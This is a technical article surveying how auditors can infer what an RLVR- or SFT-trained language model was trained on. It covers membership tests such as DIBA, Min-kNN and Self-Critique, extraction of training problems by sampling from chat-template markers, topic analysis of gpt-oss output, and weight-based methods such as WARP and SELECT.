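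The four runs trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, each with GRPO and with DAPO, for up to 60 epochs (passes through the training problems). Liu and colleagues drew both members and non-members from the test split of MATH, to reduce the chance that earlier training had included them. DIBA's AUC was 0.71 and 0.75 on the GRPO models and 0.84 and 0.82 on the DAPO models. Thirteen versions of the older tests scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Some of these subtracted the base model's score, and some used the trained model's own responses instead of the reference solution, so the comparison was fair.

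The reference penalty probably doesn't explain the difference in AUC between the DAPO runs, which had no penalty, and the GRPO runs, which had a light one. Adding a penalty of 0.1 to DAPO on the 3B model left its AUC unchanged. Raising the GRPO penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 on the same model lowered the AUC from 0.71 to 0.65, but it also cut accuracy from 0.65 to 0.53, so the model had learned less.

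An auditor making an accusation needs a test with very few false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, DIBA detected between 7 and 15 per cent of members, while the older tests detected less than 2 per cent. But the test set had only 508 problems, so a single false alarm would exceed 0.1 per cent. These figures are therefore the share of members that outranked every non-member in a small sample, and they are weak evidence of how many false alarms a search through thousands of problems would produce.

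### Which problems leave a trace

The averages conceal large differences between problems. Liu and colleagues sorted the test problems by the marks on their sampled responses and trained a separate classifier for each group:

| Problem group | GRPO 3B | DAPO 3B | GRPO 7B | DAPO 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being learned | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Both models always wrong | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
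| Both models always right | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The bottom two rows contain between 42 and 53 per cent of the test problems, depending on the run. The pass-rate weighting predicts near-chance detection on these problems, but for the GRPO models, detection is better than predicted on problems the models never solved. This may be because GRPO's penalty still acts on a group in which every answer is wrong, whereas DAPO discards the group.

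DIBA's false positives are mostly easy problems. The trained model's pass rate is the best single feature for ranking, but a problem outside the training set can also have a high pass rate if the base model was already good at such problems and training on similar ones improved it further. The divergence on these problems is usually moderate, but not low enough to outweigh the pass rate.

The test therefore works best when learning fails to generalise. Liu and colleagues trained more models on two sets of 1,000 problems, one from the original MATH training data and the other from a reworded version. After GRPO training on the original set, the 3B model had an accuracy of 0.78 on members and 0.46 on held-out problems, and DIBA separated the two almost perfectly. After training on the reworded set, the accuracies were 0.67 and 0.57, and detection was much weaker. The comparison somewhat exaggerates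 the effect, because the original set's members were already easier before training, at 0.52 against 0.41.

A classifier also has to work on the model under suspicion, not just on the auditor's practice model. Performance dropped only slightly between the 3B and 7B models when the algorithm stayed the same, but it dropped much more between GRPO and DAPO, especially at strict thresholds. Classifiers trained on the rewritten set worked fairly well on the original set. Those trained on the original set did not carry over as well to the rewritten set, probably because they had learned to rely on large gaps in accuracy. An auditor who doesn't know the training recipe would therefore do better to train the classifier on a hard case.

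DIBA also works outside mathematics when the auditor fits a new classifier. Its AUC was about 0.71 on instruction following, where code checks whether a response obeys stated constraints, and about 0.70 on tool use, where the model must call the right function with the right arguments.

Step 2 needs a checker, so using DIBA requires knowing part of V, though a partial copy can be enough. For tool use, training rewarded format, correct arguments and response length, while the audit scored only correctness. But suppose the original checker wrongly passed some incorrect answers. A model that learned to exploit this flaw on a problem might score zero both before and after training under the auditor's better checker. The problem would then be grouped with those the model never solved, where detection is weak, even though training had greatly changed the model's behaviour on it. An auditor trying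 to find out whether the checker had such a flaw therefore can't treat DIBA's results on the problems as independent evidence.

### Doing without the base model and the checker

Several other tests need neither a checker nor the base model. They rely on a side effect of RLVR, which makes a model's answers to a problem more alike as it reinforces the successful ones.

*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Min-kNN Distance, which needs only text sampled from the trained model. The test samples 32 responses to a problem and computes the edit distance between every pair, which is the share of characters or tokens that must change to turn one response into the other. It then takes each response's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that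 the responses have collapsed into a few near-copies and that the model was trained on the problem.

To track the collapse, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO problems for 200 steps, or about six epochs, without a reference penalty. They counted three-token fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred across the responses to a prompt. The count rose from 856 at step 50 to 4,673 at step 200 on training problems, and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. Most of the convergence therefore also occurred on problems the model had not trained on, so the test has to detect the remaining difference.

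Min-kNN had an average AUC of 0.70 across eight models. Four were public RLVR models, tested with their training problems as members and problems from AIME, MATH-500 and other collections as non-members. Zhang and colleagues trained the other four on synthetic logic puzzles, so members and non-members came from the same source. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on the public models and from 0.57 to 0.80 on the puzzle models.

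The puzzle results are better evidence than the public-model results, because most of the non-members for the public models were hard competition problems. A model may give more varied answers to hard problems whether or not it was trained on them. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, scored 0.61 to 0.72 on the public models but 0.44 to 0.59 on the puzzles, which shows that something other than RLVR separated members from non-members on the public models. Min-kNN's average fell much less, from 0.72 to 0.68, so its signal doesn't seem to come mainly from the choice of problems.

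A positive result can mean that the model trained on a near-duplicate of the problem rather than the problem itself. When Zhang and colleagues had another model paraphrase the DAPO training prompts, Min-kNN's AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. This robustness helps an auditor who suspects that a developer reworded a benchmark. A positive result also doesn't establish that RLVR was responsible. On a model trained by SFT on another reasoning model's answers, the test detected the prompts behind those answers with an AUC of 0.76.

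*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same narrowing in the model's uncertainty, using a method called Self-Critique. The auditor first gets the model's greedy answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, then shows the model this answer and asks for a different line of reasoning. Despite the method's name, the prompt doesn't ask for a critique. The auditor then computes the entropy at each token of both answers. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the two entropy sequences, reduced when the answers differ in length. A model that can't depart from its first line of reasoning gets a high score. The method requires token probabilities, though the top three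 at each step are almost enough.

To test the method, Tao and colleagues added half of the AIME 2024 and 2025 questions to an RLVR training set of 46,000 mathematics problems, and 50 logic puzzles to each of two smaller RLVR training sets. The average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Each AIME result is based on only 15 problems that were in the training set and 15 that were not, so an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09.

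When Zhang and colleagues later trained the same two models on the logic puzzles by the same procedure, Self-Critique scored 0.43 to 0.54, compared with the 0.63 to 0.67 that Tao and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered the scores because Self-Critique compares whole answers. Exposure to the problems during pretraining also seems to interfere with the test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Tao and colleagues found an AUC of 0.59 overall but 0.88 on the tenth of the problems with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure.

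Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, leave the output aside and work with activations. They generate problems similar to the candidate, blank out key information in each one, and run all the versions through the trained model. At every layer they take three measurements:

- how far the candidate's activations move when the information disappears, compared with the similar problems;
- how closely the direction of that movement matches the average direction for the similar problems;
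- how much the activations vary across paraphrases of the blanked candidate, again compared with the similar problems.

A problem used in training should move further, move in a more typical direction and vary less across paraphrases. The final score averages a problem's deviations from a reference set of clean problems over all layers and measurements, so the auditor needs the weights and some problems that training certainly didn't use.

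The results vary widely between models. In tests on three public models, each with 30 training problems and 30 questions from AIME 2026, the AUC was 0.80 on LIMR, 0.63 on Eurus and 0.54 on Olmo. The last two are within about two standard errors of chance. The LIMR result is stronger, but perplexity alone gave an AUC of 0.73 on that model, and the AIME 2026 questions are recent enough that earlier training is unlikely to have included them. The test may therefore be detecting a problem's age or source. Gwak and colleagues also continued training LIMR on the same 30 training problems, and the AUC went from 0.80 to 0.72 and then 0.81 over two epochs. If the score mainly measured how much the model had trained on a problem, we would expect the AUC to rise. Running the test on the base model would help settle this, because RLVR could not have caused any separation found there.

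### When training sees each problem only a few times

DIBA's main results come from far more repetition than many recipes use. With 60 epochs and 16 responses per visit, each problem produced up to 960 sampled responses. The other experiments used much lighter exposure:

| Test and task | Visits per member | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap, MATH-500 problems | 2 | gap grew from 0.009 to 0.082 |
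| DIBA, instruction following and tool use | 2 | AUC 0.71 and 0.70 |
| Self-Critique, AIME and logic puzzles | 2 or 3 | AUC 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Min-kNN, logic puzzles | 3 | AUC 0.57 to 0.80 |
| DIBA, mathematics | up to 60 | AUC 0.71 to 0.84 |

The tasks in the table differ too much to show whether repetition matters, but it clearly matters within a single run. On mathematics, DIBA starts near chance and improves as the accuracy gap between training problems and held-out problems widens. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, training problems had only 2 per cent more recurring fragments than unseen ones at step 50, after about one and a half epochs. By step 100, at about three epochs, they had 33 per cent more.

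The number of visits is also an incomplete measure of exposure. DIBA's runs on instruction following and tool use had batches of 32 prompts, compared with 512 in its mathematics runs. Each prompt in the smaller batches therefore made up a much larger part of its update, which may be why two epochs were enough to leave a trace.

These results suggest that single-problem tests will do little better than chance when a training recipe draws each problem about once from a large set, in large batches. None of the experiments in the table tested that case. The closest is the two-visit accuracy gap, which took 64 problems on each side to detect any difference.

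### From single problems to a problem type

That gap also makes pooling attractive. Accuracy on a single problem is weak evidence, but an average over many problems can be precise. Perhaps an auditor could run a weak test on each of a hundred geometry problems and combine the results to reach a firm verdict on whether training included geometry.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose the score for problem i of type k is

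$$s_i = d\,m_i + b_k + \varepsilon_i$$

Here m is 1 if training used the problem and 0 otherwise, and d is the effect of training on it. The noise ε is independent between problems and has a standard deviation of 1. The shift b is the same for all problems of one type, whether or not training used them, and has a standard deviation of τ across types. Generalisation is one source of b, since training on some problems raises the pass rate on others like them. The difficulty of the type and the format of its answers also contribute to b.

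Averaging n scores reduces the noise to 1/√n but leaves b untouched. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the chance that a type whose sampled problems were all in training outranks a type with none is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\,(1/n+\tau^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A test with an AUC of 0.70 within a type corresponds to d ≈ 0.74, which gives these values:

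| Problems pooled | No shared shift | τ half as large as d | τ as large as d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Without a shared shift, ten problems are enough for a fairly reliable verdict, and a hundred make it almost certain. If the shift is typically as large as the effect of practice, the auditor is wrong about one time in four even with an unlimited supply of problems. These figures follow from the assumptions above, and no experiment described here measures τ. DIBA's false positives suggest that τ isn't small, because those problems improved without being in the training set.

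The usual standard error would not tell an auditor whether generalisation had caused a shift. With 100 problems, the standard error of the average is 0.1, so a shift of 0.74 caused by generalisation alone would be more than seven standard errors from zero and could be mistaken for evidence that the problems were trained on.

A comparison group can remove the bias. Dai and colleagues compared problems the model had trained on with held-out problems from the same benchmark, and a shift common to both groups cancels in the difference. A company that suspects a competitor of using its private problem set could do the same if it had withheld a random subset of the problems. Comparing the released problems with the withheld ones would leave only the effect of training, and pooling would help because each extra pair reduces the noise. The result would apply to that particular list of problems.

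This test doesn't extend to a whole problem type. An auditor who wants to know whether training included geometry usually has no list of the geometry problems in D and has to supply new ones. For all of these, m is zero, so the pooled score contains only b and noise. A high b might mean that the model practised geometry and the skill carried over to the new problems, but it might equally mean that practice in algebra improved geometry. Subtracting the score of held-out geometry problems no longer helps, because they share the shift that the auditor is trying to explain.

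Pooling also can't create a signal where individual problems have none. If half the training set was arithmetic that the base model had already mastered, averaging DIBA's scores over thousands of arithmetic problems would still give little evidence that arithmetic was in the training set.

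## Sampling the trained model for its training problems

Membership tests need candidate problems. An auditor who lacks them can generate some with the model itself, by running it many thousands of times on an empty or nearly empty prompt and collecting the output. The auditor hopes that the problems in the output resemble D.

Sampling a trained model may reveal some of its training problems. Chat models receive every conversation in a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. The user's question normally follows the first marker, so if the auditor supplies only that marker, the model usually continues with a question. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers introduce these markers only after pretraining, so the text that follows them should resemble post-training data. An earlier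 project, Magpie, had used the same method to make synthetic training data, and Barbero and colleagues wanted to know how much of such output repeats real data. The method requires full control over the model's input, which open weights allow but commercial chat services normally don't.

### Matching generated text to training data

Checking the output requires a model with public training data. For SFT, Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model whose supervised stage had 939,000 examples. They ran every generation and every training example through an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into vectors that point in similar directions. The dot product of two vectors, each scaled to length one, measures how similar the texts are. They matched each generation to its highest-scoring training example and counted a score above 0.95 as memorisation, a threshold they chose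 by reading examples.

Comparing the texts character by character would have missed most of these matches. One generated arithmetic question had the same numbers and correct answer as a training example, but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.986 by embedding but only 0.699 by edit distance, below the usual threshold of 0.9. They estimate that character matching undercounts the extractable data by a factor of at least ten.

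Two texts can also have a high embedding similarity when their details differ. In one pair scoring 0.95, both texts ask how tall Emily is now, but she starts at 54 inches in one and 55 in the other, and the sibling changes from a brother to a sister. In another pair, scoring 0.97, both texts give instructions for rounding a list of integers to powers of two, but the lists have no number in common. Such matches would be poor evidence in a dispute over a particular private problem, but they are useful to an auditor looking for problem types. The score still needs a baseline, because a common textbook question might have a close match among 939,000 examples even if the model had trained on none of them.

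The marker that opens the user's turn appears to help. Over 1,000 generations each, the average best score was 0.892 with that marker and 0.857 with only the marker that begins a document.

To measure coverage, Barbero and colleagues reversed the search and looked for each training example's best match among a million generations. Some examples had much closer matches than others. An example was more likely to have a close match if pretraining or mid-training (a later stage on higher-quality text) had included similar ones, or if the training set contained many versions of the same problem. The effect of repeated versions is useful for estimating D because it ties the output to frequency, but the effect of pretraining and mid-training means the output also depends on data from before the stage under investigation.

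They also trained a smaller OLMo 2 base model by SFT on about 930,000 extracted examples. It matched the original recipe on most benchmarks but scored 0.50 on an instruction-following test, compared with 0.66 when they trained on the real data. They suspect that their sample contained too few instruction-following examples. If so, the sample had the wrong proportions even for SFT, which directly raises the probability of written answers.

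### Extracting problems after RLVR

For reinforcement learning, Barbero and colleagues used Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers trained from the Qwen2.5 base model on public problems. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO compares rewards with a learned estimate of the expected reward, while GRPO compares them with the group's mean reward.

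The paper reports generating 100,000 texts from the first part of the model's template. The model very consistently produced a question, then a chain of reasoning, then an answer. Some of the questions were in the training set word for word, including one on the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2)/(2 + 3z), which the model solved correctly. The paper gives no count of these verbatim copies.

The prompt in this experiment described a conversation in which a user asks a question, included an instruction to put the final answer in a box (a convention of mathematical typesetting), and ended with the words "This is the problem:". Because this is all ordinary English, the Qwen2.5 base model could also continue it, quite possibly with a mathematics question. The argument about special markers is therefore weaker for this model than for OLMo 2. Samples from the base model after the same prompt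 would show how much RLVR had contributed, but Barbero and colleagues report none.

They also tested whether extracted problems could replace the real ones. They trained their own model from the Qwen2.5 7B base, using the 57,000-problem version of the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes some of its length and difficulty biases. They then sampled 100,000 texts from this model and used Google's Gemini 2.5 to filter out invalid, incomplete and incorrect ones. They drew 57,000 problems at random from the rest and trained a fresh copy of the base model on only those. It scored comparably to the first model on the mathematics benchmarks AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

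A developer who wanted to keep a problem set private should find this worrying, since a competitor could get much of its benefit from the released weights. The result is weaker evidence that the extracted set resembles the original. Training on very different data can raise the same scores, as the best single-problem run in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* did on MATH-500. Gemini's filtering also changed the sample. A useful comparison would be a third run on 57,000 problems written by the untrained base model and filtered in the same way. If that run did equally well, the retraining test would provide little evidence about the original problems.

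### Why would a question become more likely?

The most puzzling result is that many of the training questions themselves were more likely under the trained model. Barbero and colleagues computed the likelihood of each of 142,770 training questions under the Qwen2.5 base model and under Open-Reasoner-Zero, and some rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. If these figures apply after the prompt used for sampling, a question at 10⁻¹¹ would appear about once in 100 billion generations, and one at 10⁻⁵ about once in 100,000.

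RLVR does not directly change how likely the model is to write a training question. The policy gradient contains the probability of a response given the question, π(y | x), but not the probability of the question. In an idealised model with separate parameters for writing questions and answering them, training would leave the questions' probabilities the same as in the base model, whatever D was. Any change in those probabilities must therefore come through parameters that the two tasks share.

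For SFT, which usually leaves the question out of its loss as well, Barbero and colleagues sketch how this could happen. A small step that makes the answer more likely also makes the question more likely if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. Weighting each sampled response by its advantage gives the corresponding expression for RLVR:

$$\Delta\log\pi(x)\;\approx\;\eta\sum_i A_i\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_i\mid x),\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(x)\big\rangle$$

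Here η is the step size, A_i is the advantage of response y_i, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Under GRPO the advantages sum to zero, so any alignment with the question's gradient that all the responses share cancels out. The question becomes more likely only if the correct responses align with its gradient better than the wrong ones do. This could happen if, say, correct responses restate the problem more faithfully. The solution to the polynomial division began by repeating the whole expression.

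The same expression applies to a question z that training never used. Replacing the second gradient with z's gradient gives the change in z's probability, which need not be smaller than the change for x. A rise on training questions could therefore have at least three explanations.

1. **Learning tied to the particular question.** Updates from x raise the probability of x more than that of similar questions, through the alignment just described. Only this would make the rise evidence of membership.
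2. **Earlier exposure.** The base model may have met the question in pretraining, as Qwen models seem to have met some public mathematics problems, and RLVR may make that memory easier to reach. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, for an effect of this kind with private data. Its probes include requests for the email addresses of Enron employees.
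3. **A general shift towards mathematical text.** A model that writes more mathematics questions overall gives each of them a larger probability.

The original likelihoods are some evidence of earlier exposure. If a 50-token question has a total probability of 10⁻¹¹, the geometric mean probability per token is about 0.60. If that mean were 0.2, the total would be about 10⁻³⁵. So either the questions in this range were short, or the base model already found them very predictable. Standard mathematical phrasing could explain some of that predictability, and so could earlier exposure to the questions.

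A shift in subject matter can't easily explain a millionfold rise on its own. The probability of a question is the probability of writing its type multiplied by the probability of that question within the type. If the base model wrote a mathematics question one time in ten and the trained model always does, the first factor has grown only tenfold. The second must then have grown 100,000-fold. That growth needn't be specific to training questions, because RLVR tends to concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely. In the 50-token example, raising the average token probability from 0.60 to 0.79 is enough to produce the whole millionfold rise.

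To separate the explanations, a researcher could withhold a random part of the problem set before training and compare the change in likelihood on the two parts. Newly written questions of the same type, which cannot have been in the pretraining data, would make a useful third group. In their pure forms, the explanations predict the following:

| Explanation | Training questions | Withheld questions | Newly written questions |
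|---|---|---|---|
| Learning tied to the question | rise | little change | little change |
| Earlier exposure | rise | similar rise | little change |
| General shift | rise | similar rise | similar rise |

No one seems to have published this comparison for the text of the questions. Dai and colleagues came closest, but they scored reference solutions, which became less likely by the same amount for training problems and held-out ones. RLVR can therefore change the likelihood of mathematical text considerably without favouring the training problems. This makes a rise in the likelihood of training questions hard to interpret without held-out questions for comparison, though the result for solutions may not hold for questions.

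The figures for Open-Reasoner-Zero show that prompt likelihoods can change. Tao and colleagues adapted the older membership tests to score responses because they believed that RLVR changes the distribution of responses and not the likelihood of the prompt. Their models, with their split of the AIME questions, would suit the missing experiment, although groups that small would reveal only a large difference.

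### The topics gpt-oss produces

Without a published training set, an auditor can still look at which topics dominate a model's output. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 without their training data. That month, the researcher Jack Morris posted a social media thread analyzing 10 million texts generated by the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and found that mathematics and code dominated. A later paper gives a better documented measurement.

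Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, sampled 16,000 texts from each of sixteen open models without a chat template. Each text began from one of 36 short openings with no topic, such as "Let's break this down." or a punctuation mark. A language model then labelled each text by subject. The gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1 per cent of their texts and mathematics in 24.6 per cent. Programming and mathematics together made up 22.7 per cent of the Qwen models' output and 19.9 per cent of DeepSeek's.

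The finer categories suggest more about what gpt-oss trained on. In programming, it most often wrote about algorithm design and algorithmic problem solving, while the Llama and Qwen models mostly produced general Python material. In mathematics, it most often wrote about number theory, while the other families most often wrote about algebra, often at the level of basic arithmetic. Kwon and Zou had another model grade the difficulty, and it rated 68.2 per cent of gpt-oss's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6 per cent of Llama's. In one sample, gpt-oss worked through what looked like a problem from the USA Computing Olympiad. It is therefore reasonable to guess that gpt-oss practised competition programming.

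It is harder to say when gpt-oss was trained on competition problems. OpenAI has disclosed both a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage for the model. thezvi's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes OpenAI's statement that post-training used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3, an earlier reasoning model. Either stage could have produced the model's tendency to generate competition problems, and so could pretraining. Kwon and Zou found mathematics and programming among the top five subjects for all sixteen models, and they suggest that this is because such material is common in training data.

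Their comparison of models within a family is also a reason not to attribute the mix to RLVR. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B, which differ in how they reason, had topic distributions with a similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical. Most of the mix therefore appears to come from what the two versions share.

### Good guesses at types, poor estimates of shares

Free generation is useful for listing problem types. An auditor who had never thought of testing for number theory would see it in the output and could then collect number theory problems from elsewhere. The output may also reveal a format, such as the multiple-choice exam questions that Qwen models often wrote, which Kwon and Zou attribute to exam data in Qwen's training.

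Each item on the list is still only a hypothesis. One DeepSeek sample was laid out like a saved conversation, with a mathematics question labelled as coming from a human and a solution labelled as coming from GPT. Kwon and Zou note that it might be a memorised training example or an invention in the same style. A membership test can't easily settle such cases. The auditor has selected problems that the model is likely to write, so a test based on likelihood may wrongly flag even invented ones as training examples. The test would need a comparison group of generated problems known to be absent from training.

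If a type of problem is missing from the samples, training may still have included it. Less than 0.2 per cent of gpt-oss's texts concerned law, yet Kwon and Zou say that its performance on legal benchmarks isn't necessarily worse than that of other models. RLVR rewards a model only for how well it handles questions about a subject, not for how often it raises the subject.

For the same reason, a subject's share of the output is a poor estimate of its share of D, and taking more samples doesn't fix this. If a quarter of 100,000 independent texts are mathematics, the standard error is only 0.14 percentage points, but the estimate is of how often the model writes mathematics when it starts a text. Doubling the number of geometry problems in training might not make the model any more likely to write one.

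The prompt list for DeepSeek's R1 is public, which allows a rough comparison with what DeepSeek models wrote unprompted. Mathematics and code made up 29 per cent of the list and 19.9 per cent of the output. Religion made up 4.6 per cent of the output but has no category in the list, though the large general section may have included some religious prompts. The output figures pool several DeepSeek models, and a subject's share of the list isn't its share of training, so the mismatch is only indicative.

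The auditor's own choices also affect the shares:

- **The opening text.** When Kwon and Zou placed an opening such as "Let's think step by step." inside a complete user's turn, the models often replied by asking what the user wanted to think about. Different styles of opening without the template also gave somewhat different mixes of topics.
- **The sampling rule.** Kwon and Zou sampled each token from the most likely options that together held 90 per cent of the probability. This is a common setting, but it can remove a rare subject if the word that would introduce it falls in the last 10 per cent.
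- **The unit of counting.** OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b uses over 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. Counting tokens instead of texts would therefore inflate the share of hard mathematics.

### Subtracting the base model

An obvious remedy is to sample the base model in the same way and look only at what changed. An invented example shows why this is necessary:

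| | Mathematics | Code | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's output | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Trained model's output | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Change in percentage points | +20 | +10 | −30 |
| Trained share divided by base share | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The base model already wrote twice as much mathematics as code, so the same ratio in the trained model is no evidence of what RLVR did. An auditor who sampled only the trained model would conclude that mathematics was twice as common as code in training.

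The example also shows why subtraction isn't enough. Mathematics gained twice as much as code in percentage points, but both grew by the same ratio. Choosing between these measures requires a rule for how practice on a subject changes the model's tendency to write about it, and RLVR's objective doesn't provide one.

Shares also have to add up to 100 per cent, so one subject's gain can hide another's. Suppose a base model writes 40 per cent mathematics, 40 per cent code and 20 per cent other text. If training multiplies the weight of mathematics by 4 and that of code by 1.5, the new shares are about 67, 25 and 8 per cent. Code's share falls from 40 to 25 per cent, even though training raised its weight relative to other text.

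Even a correct measure of the change would not show what caused it. Training on mathematics might make a model more likely to write any self-contained task with a definite answer, including programming tasks. The output would then contain more code even though D contained none.

The baseline also has practical problems. If a base model never trained on the chat template's markers, its output after them is a poor guide to what it would otherwise write. A prompt in ordinary words avoids this, and Open-Reasoner-Zero would be a good place to start because its prompt is in English and its base model is public. OpenAI released no base model for gpt-oss. VentureBeat reported that Morris later tried to reverse the post-training of gpt-oss-20b and recover something closer to the pretrained model. But his version starts from the trained weights, so it may retain some of what the auditor is trying to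 subtract. Even a perfect reconstruction of the pretrained model would lack the supervised stage, so comparing it with the released model would combine the effects of that stage with those of RLVR.

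## Estimating domain shares from weights, activations and logits

The weight difference looks more promising than the model's free output, which is a poor guide to the shares of D. The difference is the sum of all the updates, and practice on mathematics should push the weights in a somewhat different direction from practice on code. An auditor who knew those directions might be able to work out how much of the movement came from each domain.

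*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea for fine-tuned models. The auditor needs both sets of weights and a probe set, which is a small labelled sample from every domain that training might have used. The probe set doesn't have to match the training mix. The method works as follows.

1. Blend the base and trained weights at 15 evenly spaced points between the two models, to stand in for the checkpoints that the developer never released.
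2. At each blend, compute the gradient of the loss on every probe example and measure how far the downhill direction points along the remaining path to the trained model.
3. Rescale the scores at each blend to run from 0 to 1, then average them by domain.
4. Convert the domain averages into shares.

The alignment score in step 2 is

$$m_{i,t}=\frac{\big\langle -\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta_t),\;\theta_{\text{trained}}-\theta_t\big\rangle}{\lVert\theta_{\text{trained}}-\theta_t\rVert},\qquad \theta_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha_t\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

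where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and α_t runs from near 0 to near 1. If training used a lot of code, a small step towards the trained model should reduce the loss on code quickly, so code examples should get high scores.

Step 4 has two versions. The first averages each domain's scores over all the blends and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the averages and scales them to add up to 1. The softmax's temperature controls how uneven the shares can be. At a temperature of 1, no share can be more than about 2.7 times another, because the averages all lie between 0 and 1. The auditor can't determine the right temperature from the two models. The second version trains a small neural network on practice models with known mixes to predict the shares from the scores at all 15 blends.

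### WARP's accuracy

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two early language models. They used four text collections and treated the classes within each as domains. In AG News, for example, a domain is a news topic, and in Yelp it is a level of sentiment in a review. For each collection, they drew 40 random mixes of the domains and fine-tuned both models on 5,000 examples of each mix. All runs were supervised.

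The table gives the average absolute error in a domain's share, using the best way of blending the weights for each version of WARP:

| Estimate | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every domain | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Pooled membership test | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with softmax | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

An error of 0.046 means the estimate for a domain is off by about 5 percentage points on average. The pooled membership test counts the probe examples in each domain whose loss fell by more than a threshold.

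With the trained network, WARP had the lowest average error on both models, but it beat the pooled test on only four of the eight combinations of model and collection. It did worst on Yahoo, which has ten topics. With GPT-2, its error there was 0.063, compared with 0.059 for the pooled test and 0.069 for equal shares. This is a concern for anyone who wants to split D into many domains.

The softmax version is weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. It did worse than the pooled test on BERT, although they write that it outperforms every baseline. In a separate check with GPT-2 on AG News, its error was 0.175 after 9 epochs, 0.183 after 12 and 0.193 after 18, compared with 0.179 for guessing equal shares.

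Even the trained network's results probably overstate what an outside auditor could achieve. It learned from 32 of the 40 models and predicted the mixes of the other eight, so the models it learned from shared their base, data source and training recipe with the models under test. Using classes as domains may also have made the task easier. If the models were learning to predict those same classes, as is usual with these collections, they could lower their loss by predicting the common classes more often, which would leave a direct trace of the proportions. A model that solves mathematics and code problems never has to predict a problem's domain.

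### What the alignment scores add up to

With straight-line blending, the path from every blend to the trained model points the same way. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives a simple result for the total alignment:

$$\int_0^1\big\langle -\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta_\alpha),\;\theta_{\text{trained}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\big\rangle\,d\alpha=\ell_i(\theta_{\text{base}})-\ell_i(\theta_{\text{trained}})$$

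If the auditor skips the rescaling in step 3, an example's average alignment is the fall in its loss divided by the distance between the two models. That distance is the same for every domain, so the softmax version relies on roughly the same information as the pooled membership test, which starts from the fall in loss and needs no gradients. The match is only approximate because the rescaling changes how much each blend counts. This is a derivation from WARP's formula that Huang and colleagues don't mention, but it would explain why the softmax version has no clear advantage over the pooled test.

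The trained network could learn more, because it receives the scores at each blend separately. Two domains with the same total fall in loss might differ in where along the path the loss falls. For example, the loss might fall early in an easy domain and then level off.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the blends with real checkpoints saved during training, the softmax version's error on BERT rose from 0.086 to 0.214, which is worse than a random guess. They attribute the weaker results with real checkpoints to noise in the training path. The derivation suggests that bends in the path may also contribute. When a path bends, the direction to the final model changes from one checkpoint to the next, and the scores no longer add up to the fall in loss.

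### Searching public text for a match

WARP can divide D only among domains the auditor listed in advance. SELECT, the method in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025), instead searches a large pool of public text for examples that would have moved the base model in the direction training moved it.

For a classifier, SELECT first uses the trained model to label every text in the pool. It then computes each text's gradient at several blends of the two models. To save memory, it uses only the final layer's gradient, compressed to 4,096 numbers. Finally, it builds a set one text at a time, each time adding the text that brings the set's combined gradient closest to the direction of the weight change.

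Building the set gradually matters because the individual texts with the highest scores are often near-copies of each other. On AG News, a model trained on the 1,000 top-scoring texts reached an accuracy of 48 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for 1,000 random texts. SELECT did better than both:

| Task | Random texts | SELECT | Original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
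| DBPedia (encyclopaedia topics), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
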